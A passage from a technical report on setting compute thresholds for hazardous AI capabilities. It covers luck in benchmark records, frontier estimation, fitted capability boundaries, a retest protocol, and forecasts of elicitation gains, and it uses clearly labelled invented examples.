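Luck also affects records on widely used tests. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with scores for 173 models, counting each combination of model and scaffold separately. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and recorded how much higher the top model scored on that draw than on all 500 tasks. They averaged the difference over 5,000 draws and multiplied it by √(268/500), because luck matters less on a larger test. The two models tied for first place scored 79.2%, of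 which about 0.9 points was luck. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking the models on half of each test's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 tests, the winners' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. An analyst could apply the same correction to an envelope by ranking only the models at or below a given level of compute, but it would not correct for unpublished attempts.

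Some of the gain from repeated attempts is real, so removing all of it would be a mistake. A team that tries 20 scaffolds on B may find one that is better, and that improvement is the latent capability the analyst is looking for. To separate real improvement from luck, the team can run the winning scaffold once more on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

The number of records can also help distinguish progress from luck. If every attempt is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, attempt n has a 1/n chance of being the best so far. The expected number of records is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5, in 100 attempts, and about 7.5 in 1,000. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) counted records in nine fields, including 385 AI tasks with more than 10,000 algorithms. Records became rarer as attempts accumulated but were still more frequent than this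 baseline, so luck alone does not explain them. The AI data do not separate new methods from new models.

Yin and Wang also found that records come in bursts, and that a long wait since the last record usually means a long wait for the next. A few months without a record are some evidence that the threshold will not change for a while, but they are a poor basis for a long-term forecast because the total number of records varied so much between tasks.

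### Frontier estimation in economics

Economists have long used the same curve to study how efficiently firms turn an input, such as labour, into an output. The frontier is the most that any firm could produce with a given amount of input. One standard estimate of it is the free disposal hull, which is the highest output seen among firms that used that much input or less. With training compute as the input and test scores as the output, the free disposal hull is E(C, t).

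"Free disposal" is the assumption that extra input never reduces what a firm can produce, because the firm could leave it unused. The assumption is reasonable for training compute, since a developer with 10^26 FLOP can train a model using only 10^25 FLOP.

The related method of data envelopment analysis also allows mixtures of firms. As *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (2025) explains, the free disposal hull is the special case in which each firm's weight in the mixture must be 0 or 1. *CP-Agent* (2026), which presents an AI agent for programming contests, uses mixtures to find the lowest cost per problem for a target score, by drawing a straight line between two efficient methods. A user can reach a point on that line by sending half the problems to the cheap method and half to the expensive one. But nobody can train a model that is half one model and half another,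 so a line between two models is only a guess about a model that does not exist.

Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010), in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory*, worked out how far the hull is likely to be from the true frontier. If no firm reports more than it produced, the hull is never above the frontier, and it gets closer as the number of firms grows. A sparse record therefore makes a dated threshold too high. In one of their simulations, with firms spread evenly below a straight-line frontier from 0 to 1, the hull was too low by about 0.013 on average with 5,000 firms. Their formula gives about 0.09 for 100 firms. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of firms, so halving it takes four times as many.

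They also propose an estimate that does not depend on the single best firm. For the evenly spread case, take the k-th highest and the 2k-th highest outputs among firms at or below the chosen input, and call them y_k and y_2k. The estimated frontier is

y_k + (y_k − y_2k)/(√2 − 1).

If the top outputs are close together, the frontier is probably just above them, and if they are far apart, it may be much higher. This estimate comes with a confidence band, a range that should contain the true frontier a stated share of the time. In the simulation, 95% bands contained it about 95% of the time, even with only about 300 firms. Daouia and colleagues find that reasonable bands require about 1,000 firms when the analyst also has to estimate how thinly firms are spread near the frontier, so seven AI systems are far too few.

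The new estimate is also less sensitive to extreme observations. Daouia and colleagues tried both methods on 4,000 French post offices, with labour as the input and delivered mail as the output. Removing four extreme offices changed the hull drastically but barely affected the new estimate. An upper envelope of AI scores is as sensitive as the hull, which is why some researchers fit a curve to a high quantile of the scores instead.

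Economic theory cannot establish whether a curve of the best known AI scores is too high or too low overall. Lucky scores can raise the curve above the true frontier, while weak elicitation and missing models can keep it below, so better testing has to reduce both errors.

### A retest protocol

A government or testing institute could avoid most of these problems by retesting the same old models on a schedule:

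1. Choose about ten old open-weight models with known training compute, including several just below the current threshold, and keep the panel fixed.
2. Write two sets of tasks for the hazard and keep both secret. Use one set to search for the best method for each model, and the other to score that method once.
3. Retest every six months, and also after any important new elicitation technique.
4. State the budget for each test, including tokens, number of attempts, feedback, fine-tuning data and staff time.
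5. Run each model's original method again at every retest.
6. Publish each score with its standard error, the model's release date, the test date and the version of the test.

Open-weight models are useful because a company cannot withdraw them and their training compute is usually easier to find. In the invented example, a useful panel would have several models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, where the next fall in the threshold would show up. New models belong in a separate list, so that gains from better training recipes are not mistaken for latent capability.

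Anthropic chose a six-month interval after three months proved too short. The bursts that Yin and Wang describe are a reason for the extra retests, since one breakthrough is often soon followed by others.

Rerunning the original method shows whether the test setup has changed, which testers could otherwise mistake for a change in elicitation. When METR moved to new testing software, GPT-4o's time horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better with the old software, probably because its scaffold suited them.

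Testers can detect smaller gains with more tasks. B passed by 3 points in December, which is less than the standard error on 100 questions, so there is roughly a one-in-four chance that B's true score is below 50%. About 1,100 tasks would bring the standard error down to 1.5 points. Repeated runs reduce only the variation from run to run, but they take little compute when the questions are short, and Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI also stores the prompt, response and score for every question, so others can check a record for mistakes later.

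When the tasks have to change, testers should run the whole panel on both versions. Costa compared METR's old and new time horizons for the seven models in the audit that had both, and found that the revision had both shifted and stretched the scale. To detect a 10% stretch reliably, testers would need about 31 models with the same spread of scores, or fewer models with a wider spread.

Under this protocol, B's score of 53% would be provisional until the testers confirmed it on the second set of tasks. Until then, officials should still treat 10^25 FLOP as the threshold, because a threshold set too low is easier to correct than one set too high.

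## Fitted capability boundaries in place of record scores

A single lucky or contaminated result can set the upper envelope over a wide range of compute. An analyst with scores for hundreds of models can avoid this by fitting a smooth curve near the top of the scores, without forcing it through the highest ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, call this curve a capability boundary. At each level of training compute, the boundary estimates the score that 98% of models do not exceed.

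### Why the 98th percentile is steadier than the maximum

Unlike the highest score, the 98th percentile does not tend to rise with the number of models. If scores at some level of compute follow a normal distribution, their 98th percentile is 2.05 standard deviations above the average, whether there are 100 models or 10,000. More models only make the estimate more precise. This matters because people fine-tune some models far more often than others. In early 2025, Zhang and colleagues' data included 197 models built on Llama 3 8B but only 10 built on Llama 2 70B.

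The percentile also limits the effect of outliers. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks and 48% on a hard mathematics test. The second-best models with the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they point out that a broadly useful improvement usually appears in several independent models, whereas an isolated high score may come from leaked answers.

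This steadiness is a drawback when the capability is hazardous. The 98th percentile suits a developer who wants to know what capability a given amount of compute will reliably produce, but a government wants to know the least compute with which anyone could build a dangerous model, since one such model may be enough to cause harm. If the data include 5,000 models, about 100 of them score above the boundary, so a threshold based on it may be too high.

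The percentile also depends on how many weak models people publish. If people add 100 careless fine-tunes to a group of 100 serious ones, and every careless one scores below all the serious ones, the 98th percentile of the combined group is the 96th percentile of the serious group. The threshold would then rise although no model had become less capable. An analyst could guard against both problems by retesting every model above the boundary on secret tasks and lowering the threshold if a smaller model passes.

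### Fitting the curve

Zhang and colleagues give each fine-tuned model the pre-training compute C of its base model and work with the logarithm, z = log₁₀ C. Their boundary is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

q(z) = y0 + L σ(a + βz), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The curve rises from a floor of y0 to a ceiling of y0 + L. The parameter β, which cannot be negative, sets how steeply the curve rises, and the parameter a sets where the rise occurs.

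Ordinary curve fitting would send the line through the middle of the scores. To put it near the top, Zhang and colleagues use the pinball loss, which penalises a model above the curve more than one below it. If r is a model's score minus the curve's value at the same compute, the loss is

ρ(r) = max(0.98r, −0.02r).

A model 1 point above the curve therefore adds 49 times as much to the loss as a model 1 point below. Suppose a fraction f of the models lies above the curve. Raising the curve slightly lowers the loss from those models in proportion to 0.98f and raises the loss from the rest in proportion to 0.02(1 − f). These changes balance when f is 0.02, so the best fit leaves about 2% of the models above the curve. Zhang and colleagues rounded off the corner in the loss at r = 0 to make the fitting easier, and found that moderate changes to this smoothing had little effect.

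### From a danger score to a compute threshold

To find the threshold, the analyst sets the curve equal to the danger score d and solves for z:

σ(a + βz) = (d − y0)/L

a + βz = ln[(d − y0)/(y0 + L − d)]

z* = (ln[(d − y0)/(y0 + L − d)] − a)/β.

The threshold is 10^(z*) FLOP.

Three models are far too few to estimate a percentile, but the invented release scores illustrate the algebra. The curve 0.76 σ(1.03(z − 25)) passes through all three scores: 20% at 10^24 FLOP, 38% at 10^25 and 56% at 10^26. It reaches a danger score of 50% when 1.03(z − 25) = ln(0.50/0.26) = 0.654. This gives z = 25.635, or about 4.3×10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.6×10^25 from the straight line.

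The equation has no solution in three cases:

- The danger score is at or above the ceiling, so the curve never reaches it.
- The danger score is at or below the floor, so the curve is above it at every level of compute.
- The curve is flat, because β or L is zero.

The invented curve levels off at 76% because of the type of curve chosen. Any sigmoid of this form through those three points must level off at 76% or lower, but the scores give no evidence that a larger model would stop there. The first case therefore does not mean that every amount of compute is safe.

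When the danger score is just below the ceiling, a solution exists but is unreliable, because a small change in the score moves the threshold a lot. On the invented curve, raising the danger score from 50% to 52% multiplies the threshold by 1.3, while raising it from 70% to 72% multiplies it by 2.6. If the solution lies outside the range of compute that the tested models cover, the analyst should report only that the threshold is above or below that range.

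Flat curves occur in real data. Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to public results for frontier models and found no gain from extra compute on two mathematics tests, but a clear gain on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. On an older set of six tests for open models, extra compute eventually brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU. They suspect that these tests were too old or that answers had leaked. A hazard test with a flat curve could not support a compute threshold.

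### How well the boundaries held over time

Most of the data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing results and tested about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first running to the end of June 2024 and the other three covering one quarter each, to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered.

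Their main measure of success is coverage error, the share of newer models at or below the old boundary minus the intended 98%. They calculate it separately for different ranges of compute. A negative error means more than 2% of newer models beat the boundary.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Coverage error on newer models |
|---|---|---|
| BBH: mixed reasoning tasks | 70% | within 2% |
| GPQA: hard science questions | 42% | within 2% |
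| MMLU-Pro: exam questions in many subjects | 56% | within 2% |
| MuSR: reasoning in several steps | 54% | within 2% |
| IFEval: following precise instructions | 83% | too many above the earliest boundary |
| MATH Level 5: hard mathematics problems | 54% | too many above, most clearly at first |

A coverage error within 2% can still be large relative to the 2% of models meant to exceed the boundary. At plus 2%, the highest possible error, no newer model exceeds it. At minus 2%, 4% of newer models do, twice the intended share. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid's coverage was off by 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a flat line that ignored compute. Coverage measures how many models exceed the boundary but not by how much. Pinball loss takes the distance into account, and on newer models the sigmoid's loss was about 21% lower than the flat line's. The sigmoid's loss was also stable on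 the four benchmarks with small coverage errors.

The stability is partly due to people repeatedly fine-tuning the same base models. Llama 3 8B was the most common base in all four periods, with 167, 113, 156 and 197 models. Because many of the later models are old ones with new fine-tuning, the result is more useful for estimating latent capability but is weaker evidence about better pre-training recipes. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) followed the most compute-efficient models released from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Even the lower rate would halve a threshold every three months.

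The leaderboard tested all the models with the same software, so its scores reflect differences in training but not what users could add with scaffolds, tools or much larger inference budgets. A stable boundary on this leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about a hazard such as network intrusion, where models were still improving after tens of millions of tokens. A boundary for that hazard would need scores from agents with a good scaffold and a stated inference budget.

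Testing thousands of agents would be expensive, but the analyst may not need to test them all. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that picks which models to test. It starts with models at the smallest and largest amounts of compute and on the steepest part of the curve, then adds those that provide the most information for their cost. Testing only these models produced nearly the same boundaries at about 20% of the full testing cost, and at as little as 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

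### New fine-tunes of old base models

The closest thing in these data to a direct measure of latent capability is a comparison of two groups of models released after the leaderboard closed. Zhang and colleagues separated models built on base models already on the leaderboard from those built on new families, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. In the first group, only the fine-tuning is new, so a rise in that group's boundary would be latent capability that earlier fine-tuning had missed.

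They found little such rise. The boundary fitted to the leaderboard stayed above the best scores in almost every case, for both old and new families. The main exceptions were on MATH Level 5, where the outliers appear to be models from new families. So up to a year of further fine-tuning seems to have extracted little more from the old base models on these tests. If the same were true of a hazard, most of the later fall in its dated threshold would be due to new models.

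There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. People tend to stop working on an old base model once a better one is available, so a lack of new records may reflect a lack of effort. Zhang and colleagues chose most of the additional models by their number of likes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a popular model has not necessarily been pushed to its limit. The old boundary also came from a period of intense competition for leaderboard places, which had probably already produced much of the improvement that fine-tuning could achieve. Fine-tuning could have more room to improve hazardous capabilities that nobody has competed on.

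The gap that post-training can close also depends on the type of test. Before any post-training, base models were close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. An analyst should therefore expect fine-tuning to reveal more for hazards that depend on reasoning than for those that depend mainly on recalling facts.

A stricter version of the comparison would follow one base model. Llama 3 8B has more than 100 fine-tuned versions in each period, so an analyst could calculate a high percentile for each period separately. Any rise beyond chance would come from later training, since the pre-training is the same. With 197 models, the 98th percentile is roughly the fourth-best score, so the 90th percentile would be more stable. The analyst would also have to exclude models whose gains came from a stronger teacher model or leaked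 answers.

### Small models that improved in mathematics

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a boundary based on parameter count and release date instead of compute, and the results seem to contradict this stability. For models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. But when they plotted mathematics scores against training compute, the boundary had risen mainly at high compute and little at low compute.

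The two findings are compatible because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Training compute is roughly

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes about 8×10^22 FLOP. Training it on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, the same as training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion. On a plot against compute, the small model trained on more tokens therefore appears beside much larger ones, at the end where the boundary advanced.

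Longer training probably can't explain the whole rise to 94%. The leaderboard boundary for MATH Level 5 is only 54% at 10^24 FLOP. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens would take 2.3×10^24 FLOP, only about a third of an order of magnitude more. The boundary would have to climb 40 points over that range for longer training alone to explain the rest. Better data and training in reasoning probably contributed much of the gain.

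The periods also differ. The size-based fit runs from the earliest models in the data to March 2026, while the comparison that found little gain at low compute starts in late 2024, so some of the rise may have happened before that. The size-based fit uses parameter counts and dates but not training tokens, so it cannot separate longer training from better recipes. To settle the question, an analyst would have to compare models that match in both size and training tokens.

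The later scores come largely from newer models, so the rise is poor evidence of latent capability and does not mean that the early 13-billion-parameter models could have scored 94%. It does show why a rule that used parameter count instead of training compute would go out of date quickly.

### Whether more compute means more potential

Capability boundaries and dated thresholds both depend on the assumption that a model trained with more compute generally has more potential. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. Base models often scored lower than other base models trained with less compute, but the best post-trained versions improved with compute much more consistently. But the comparison favours the post-trained models, because their boundary is based on many attempts, while each base model has only one score.

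Familiarity with the test could explain some of the disorder in base models' scores. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that one model may beat another because its training included more of the same kind of task. Giving every model the same training before the test makes comparisons more consistent, though on reasoning tasks the result depends heavily on the examples used. Post-training may reduce differences in familiarity in a similar way. If so, compute would predict a model's potential better than it predicts the base model's first score.

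Compute seems to predict general ability better than it predicts particular skills. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the six benchmark scores to a few underlying factors, three factors accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute. A hazard that depends on an unusual skill could therefore fit the assumption badly even if general exams fit it well.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how far individual models depart from the trend. They analysed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models. Even after adjusting for company and release period, they found that, among the leading developers, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more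 compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On MATH Level 5 the factor was 186.

With that much variation, ranking two models by compute often puts them in the wrong order. If efficiency is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a spread of 41 means that a model with ten times more compute than another scores higher on MMLU-Pro about 87% of the time. With three times more compute, it scores higher about 70% of the time. On MATH Level 5, a model with ten times more compute scores higher about 79% of the time. These figures are for demonstrated capability. Compute may rank models more accurately by latent capability, since some of the inefficient models may just have been poorly fine-tuned.

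Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. A dated threshold instead measures the least compute that reaches a fixed score. Among major developers, that minimum fell about 50-fold for a score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. So training compute can be the main reason the best models keep improving, while better methods rapidly reduce the compute needed for an existing capability.

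GPT-5 is a prominent exception to the usual ranking by compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI did this by giving a smaller model more reasoning training. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for.

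Under this explanation, GPT-4.5 might still have outperformed GPT-5 if OpenAI had given it the same reasoning training. In that case, the original ranking would reflect latent capability in GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't check this without access to the model. The case matters for dated thresholds either way, because a hazardous capability that first appeared in GPT-5 would be dated to less compute than GPT-4.5 used.

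Anthropic's December 2026 post, which Kaplan wrote, is a broader challenge. It responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies limit their progress partly by pre-training loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains and that total training compute is a much worse indicator of capability than loss. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

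Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish drew a similar conclusion for regulation, warning that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the recommendation is harder to dismiss as self-interested.

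Anthropic's view seems to conflict with the finding that compute explains most of the performance at the frontier, but the two rest on different models. The data from Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025, and the best model in them is GPT-4.5. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which gained much more from reasoning training, both score higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Algorithmic progress since March 2025 could also have changed how much of the performance compute explains. Both findings are compatible with larger training runs producing more capable models at a given date and with a given recipe. Better algorithms move the whole boundary towards less compute, so a boundary fitted to last year's models can be badly wrong for this year's, even if compute ranks models well within each year.

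Pre-training loss is not a good replacement for compute on the horizontal axis. The account in 机器之心 gives these figures for four OpenAI models, where a lower loss means better prediction:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 ranks first by loss, although o1 and o3 score higher. Radar Digital adds that companies calculate loss on different texts, which makes it hard to compare models across companies. A developer could also, at almost no cost, make its loss look worse without making the finished product less capable, for example by changing the final stage of pre-training.

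Loss is more useful for comparing models from the same company, where it helps show whether progress came during or after pre-training. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index, so most of the gain probably came after pre-training. A large fall in loss would instead suggest better or longer pre-training, from which we can't learn anything about earlier models.

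## Forecasts that bound future elicitation gains

The upper envelope and the capability boundary describe scores that testers have already recorded. A cap on training compute has to hold until its next review, and by then someone may have found a better way to use old models. If the government in the invented example sets a cap in December 2026 and reviews it in December 2028, it needs to know how far the threshold of 7.3×10^24 FLOP could fall in those two years.

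Retests cannot bound future elicitation gains, because testers can only try methods that already exist. Lifland and colleagues' list of enhancements, which ends in October 2023, includes many hand-designed scaffolds but no programs that design scaffolds. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes more than a dozen such programs. In a typical one, an AI model reads the records of an agent's failures, rewrites the scaffold's code and keeps the changes that pass a check. In the paper's own experiment, this raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate on 40 software tasks from 5% to 40% without changing the model.

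Much of that rise probably came from fixing a poor starting scaffold, which was 142 lines long and stopped after 12 steps. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the same model at 80% with a different simple scaffold, on a similar but not identical set of tasks. Still, nearly all the programs that Shah and Kathrotia describe date from 2025 or 2026, so an analyst in 2023 could not have included them in a retest.

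### Turning a growth rate into a bound

The forecast bound divides today's corrected threshold by the growth in elicitation that the analyst expects:

forecast bound = T / 10^(g×h),

where g is the growth in compute-equivalent gain on existing models, in orders of magnitude a year, and h is the number of years ahead. If g is 0.5, the threshold falls tenfold in two years.

The meaning of the result depends on how the analyst chose g. A central forecast uses the median growth rate, so there is an even chance that the threshold will end up lower still. A high-percentile forecast uses a faster rate, one that the analyst thinks elicitation has, say, only a 10% chance of exceeding. A true upper bound is a gain that no method could exceed. Data on past growth cannot establish such a bound, because the next invention may be better than any before it. Establishing one requires an argument about what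 the model cannot do.

Suppose the analyst's estimate of g is normally distributed with a median of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The central forecast for December 2028 is then 4.6×10^23 FLOP. The 90th percentile of g is 0.98, which gives 7.8×10^22 FLOP. A cap just below the central forecast would have about a 50% chance of being too high by the review, compared with 10% for a cap just below the lower figure.

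Few organisations publish a number for g. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one AI company a score of 25% for its treatment of post-training enhancements, because the company wrote only that it accounts for the uncertainty. It recommended that the company state the size of its safety buffer and justify it with forecasts.

### Adding up enhancements by date

The most detailed public attempt to estimate g is by Lifland and colleagues (March 2024). They listed enhancements from May 2020 to October 2023 chronologically, estimated a compute-equivalent gain for each, and combined the gains into a running total.

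Published figures tend to come from favourable tests, so the paper scales them down by judgement to estimate the gain on an average task. For example, it estimates that WebGPT's web browser gives a 20-fold gain on answering questions, and multiplies this by two-fifths to get an 8-fold gain on an average task. This adjustment is generous, because multiplying factors should normally be averaged geometrically, and a 20-fold gain on two-fifths of tasks with no gain on the rest has a geometric average of only 3.3.

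The running total also has to allow for overlap, since a second method often fixes mistakes that the first has already fixed. When Lifland and colleagues added a method to others of the same type, they raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 means that the gains multiply in full, and a power of 0 means that the smaller one adds nothing. On a test where scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a power of 0.3 is the same as counting 30% of the method's points. For tools, they started with WebGPT's gain of 8 and added two later methods with gains of 2 and 7:

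8 × 2^0.2 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16.

To combine the five types, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and raised them in turn to the powers 1, 0.6, 0.6² = 0.36, and so on. The largest gain therefore counts in full, and each further type counts for less.

| Type of enhancement | Total gain by October 2023 | Power | Contribution, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better fine-tuning data | 169 | 1 | 2.23 |
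| Choosing among several answers | 161 | 0.6 | 1.32 |
| Prompts | 45 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Scaffolds | 44 | 0.216 | 0.35 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The contributions add up to about 4.7, so the total gain is about 10^4.7. If the five gains multiplied in full, the total would be 10^8.9. The assumption about overlap changes the estimate by more than four orders of magnitude. Lifland and colleagues found surprisingly little published evidence about how enhancements combine.

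One of the few cases they found suggests less overlap than they assumed. On the question set HotpotQA, they estimated a gain of 4 for the ReAct scaffold and about 400 for LATS. The two together gave about 1,850, more than the 1,600 that multiplying the separate gains would give. They had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant.

The table also appears to contain a mistake. Adding a method in which models write their own training problems raises the running total for fine-tuning data from 30 to 134. The table gives that method a power of 0, so the total should have stayed at 30. Correcting this lowers the final figure for fine-tuning data from 169 to about 38, and the overall total from 10^4.7 to 10^4.3.

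### An order of magnitude a year

A straight line through the running totals rises by about one order of magnitude a year. Lifland and colleagues tried other values for the overlap constant of 0.6 and considered all of these defensible:

| Overlap constant | Total gain by October 2023 | Growth, in orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10^3.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 10^3.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 10^4.7 | 1 |
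| 0.8 | 10^6.4 | 1.6 |

The range from 0.6 to 1.6 comes from changing one guess while the others stay fixed, so it is not a confidence interval and the true uncertainty is larger. Lifland and colleagues warn readers not to take the slope too seriously.

They also point out that newer methods, such as LATS, tend to use more inference compute, so part of the measured growth comes from that increase. An analyst who has already allowed for a large inference budget would double-count that part by using the full slope.

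Some of their data nearly hold both the model and the budget fixed. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4 scored 81.1% with a method from July 2022, 85.1% with the Parsel scaffold from December 2022, and 91.0% with the Reflexion scaffold from March 2023. All three used roughly 30 times the ordinary inference compute. The rise from 81.1% to 91.0% is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 5.4, according to the curve that Lifland and colleagues fitted to HumanEval. That is 0.74 orders of magnitude in eight months, or 1.1 a year, which is close to their overall slope.

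This agreement is weak support because the scores come from different papers. GPT-4's score without enhancement ranged from 67% to 87% across four papers, a spread twice as large as the improvement. Researchers were also designing methods with HumanEval in mind.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. Lifland and colleagues probably omitted many enhancements that they missed or could not express as a compute-equivalent gain. They expected these omissions to roughly cancel the effect of rising inference use, but did not account for diminishing returns on a single model. Returns may also differ between models. Lifland and colleagues note OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 benefits less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 does.

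Lifland's later work is a further reason to doubt a slope of 1. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Lifland (2025) advises taking the tenfold annual figure "very lightly" and gives a best guess of about 6.3-fold a year for all software progress, including better training recipes. Enhancements alone should not contribute more than this total, although the two estimates are based on different kinds of test.

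### The invented threshold in 2028

The table applies these slopes to the December 2026 threshold of 7.3×10^24 FLOP.

| Growth, in orders of magnitude a year | December 2027 (FLOP) | December 2028 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 |
| 1 | 7.3×10^23 | 7.3×10^22 |
| 1.6 | 1.8×10^23 | 4.6×10^21 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 10 after one year and 100 after two. A government could reduce this uncertainty by reviewing the cap every year.

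The slopes are also based on less than three and a half years of data, ending in October 2023. Using them for 2028 means extending the trend by more than five years.

Retests give a more recent estimate. Model B's gain of 6.8 built up over the 19 months between its release and the December retest, or about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. A's gain of 4.1 took 33 months, or about 0.2 a year. If growth continued at B's rate, the threshold would fall to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP by December 2028. A real analyst should give such figures more weight than a general slope, because they come from tests of the specific hazard and from models whose training did not change. But two models are too few for a high-percentile forecast, and both gains include only methods known by December 2026.

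The steepest slope puts the 2028 threshold at 4.6×10^21 FLOP, which is less than the 6×10^21 FLOP Lifland and colleagues list for GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model that solved 6.4% of the HumanEval problems. For the forecast to come true, somebody would have to make a model of that class capable of breaking into networks without human help. Most people who have used such a model would think this very unlikely.

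### Ceilings on the total gain

Under the formula, the threshold can keep falling indefinitely, but a fixed model has a limited amount of latent capability to elicit. For GPT-2 at competitive programming, Lifland and colleagues put the ceiling on elicitation gains below 10^4, because they think no enhancement could make it match GPT-4.

This ceiling is lower than their own total of 10^4.7. If that total applied to GPT-2 on competitive programming, the enhancements known in October 2023 would already have been enough to bring GPT-2 past an unenhanced GPT-4. Either the total is too high, or it cannot apply to small models on hard tasks, which is the combination that matters for a cap.

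A ceiling is easy to add to the forecast. Let K be the largest total gain that elicitation could ever provide, in orders of magnitude, and let u be the part that people have already found. The threshold after h years is then

T / 10^m, where m is the smaller of g×h and K − u.

In the example, better elicitation has already lowered the crossing point from 4.6×10^25 to 7.3×10^24 FLOP, so u is 0.8. The table gives the December 2028 forecasts under different ceilings.

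| Growth, in orders of magnitude a year | Ceiling of 4, or none (FLOP) | Ceiling of 3 (FLOP) | Ceiling of 2 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.6×10^23 | 4.6×10^23 | 4.6×10^23 |
| 1 | 7.3×10^22 | 7.3×10^22 | 4.6×10^23 |
| 1.6 | 4.6×10^21 | 4.6×10^22 | 4.6×10^23 |

With a ceiling of two orders of magnitude, the disagreement about growth no longer affects the 2028 figure. It affects only how soon the threshold reaches the ceiling, which takes nine months at a slope of 1.6 and two years at 0.6. With a ceiling of four orders of magnitude, the growth rate alone determines the threshold throughout this period. For a cap that should last many years, studying the ceiling may therefore be more useful than studying the slope.

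Recent experiments give some evidence that elicitation gains have ceilings. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used a program that rewrites scaffolds to improve unchanged models, then compared the results with stronger models that kept the original scaffold. On HotpotQA, the new scaffolds made Qwen3-8B more accurate on a single attempt than Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters. But the larger model stayed ahead on the hard questions. Given 128 attempts at each, it solved 78% of them, while the small model solved 71% with its original scaffold and 71–73% with the new ones. The small model stayed behind on these questions with all 40 scaffolds that the program produced in one run.

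The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions, so the gap at 128 attempts is only two or three questions. The pattern also appeared elsewhere. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and computer applications, the best new scaffold did only as well on hard tasks as the same model did by reasoning for longer. On LawBench, which asks for the criminal charges that fit a case, a small model with a new scaffold beat a larger one by 16 points on the first attempt but trailed it by 4 points after 64 attempts.

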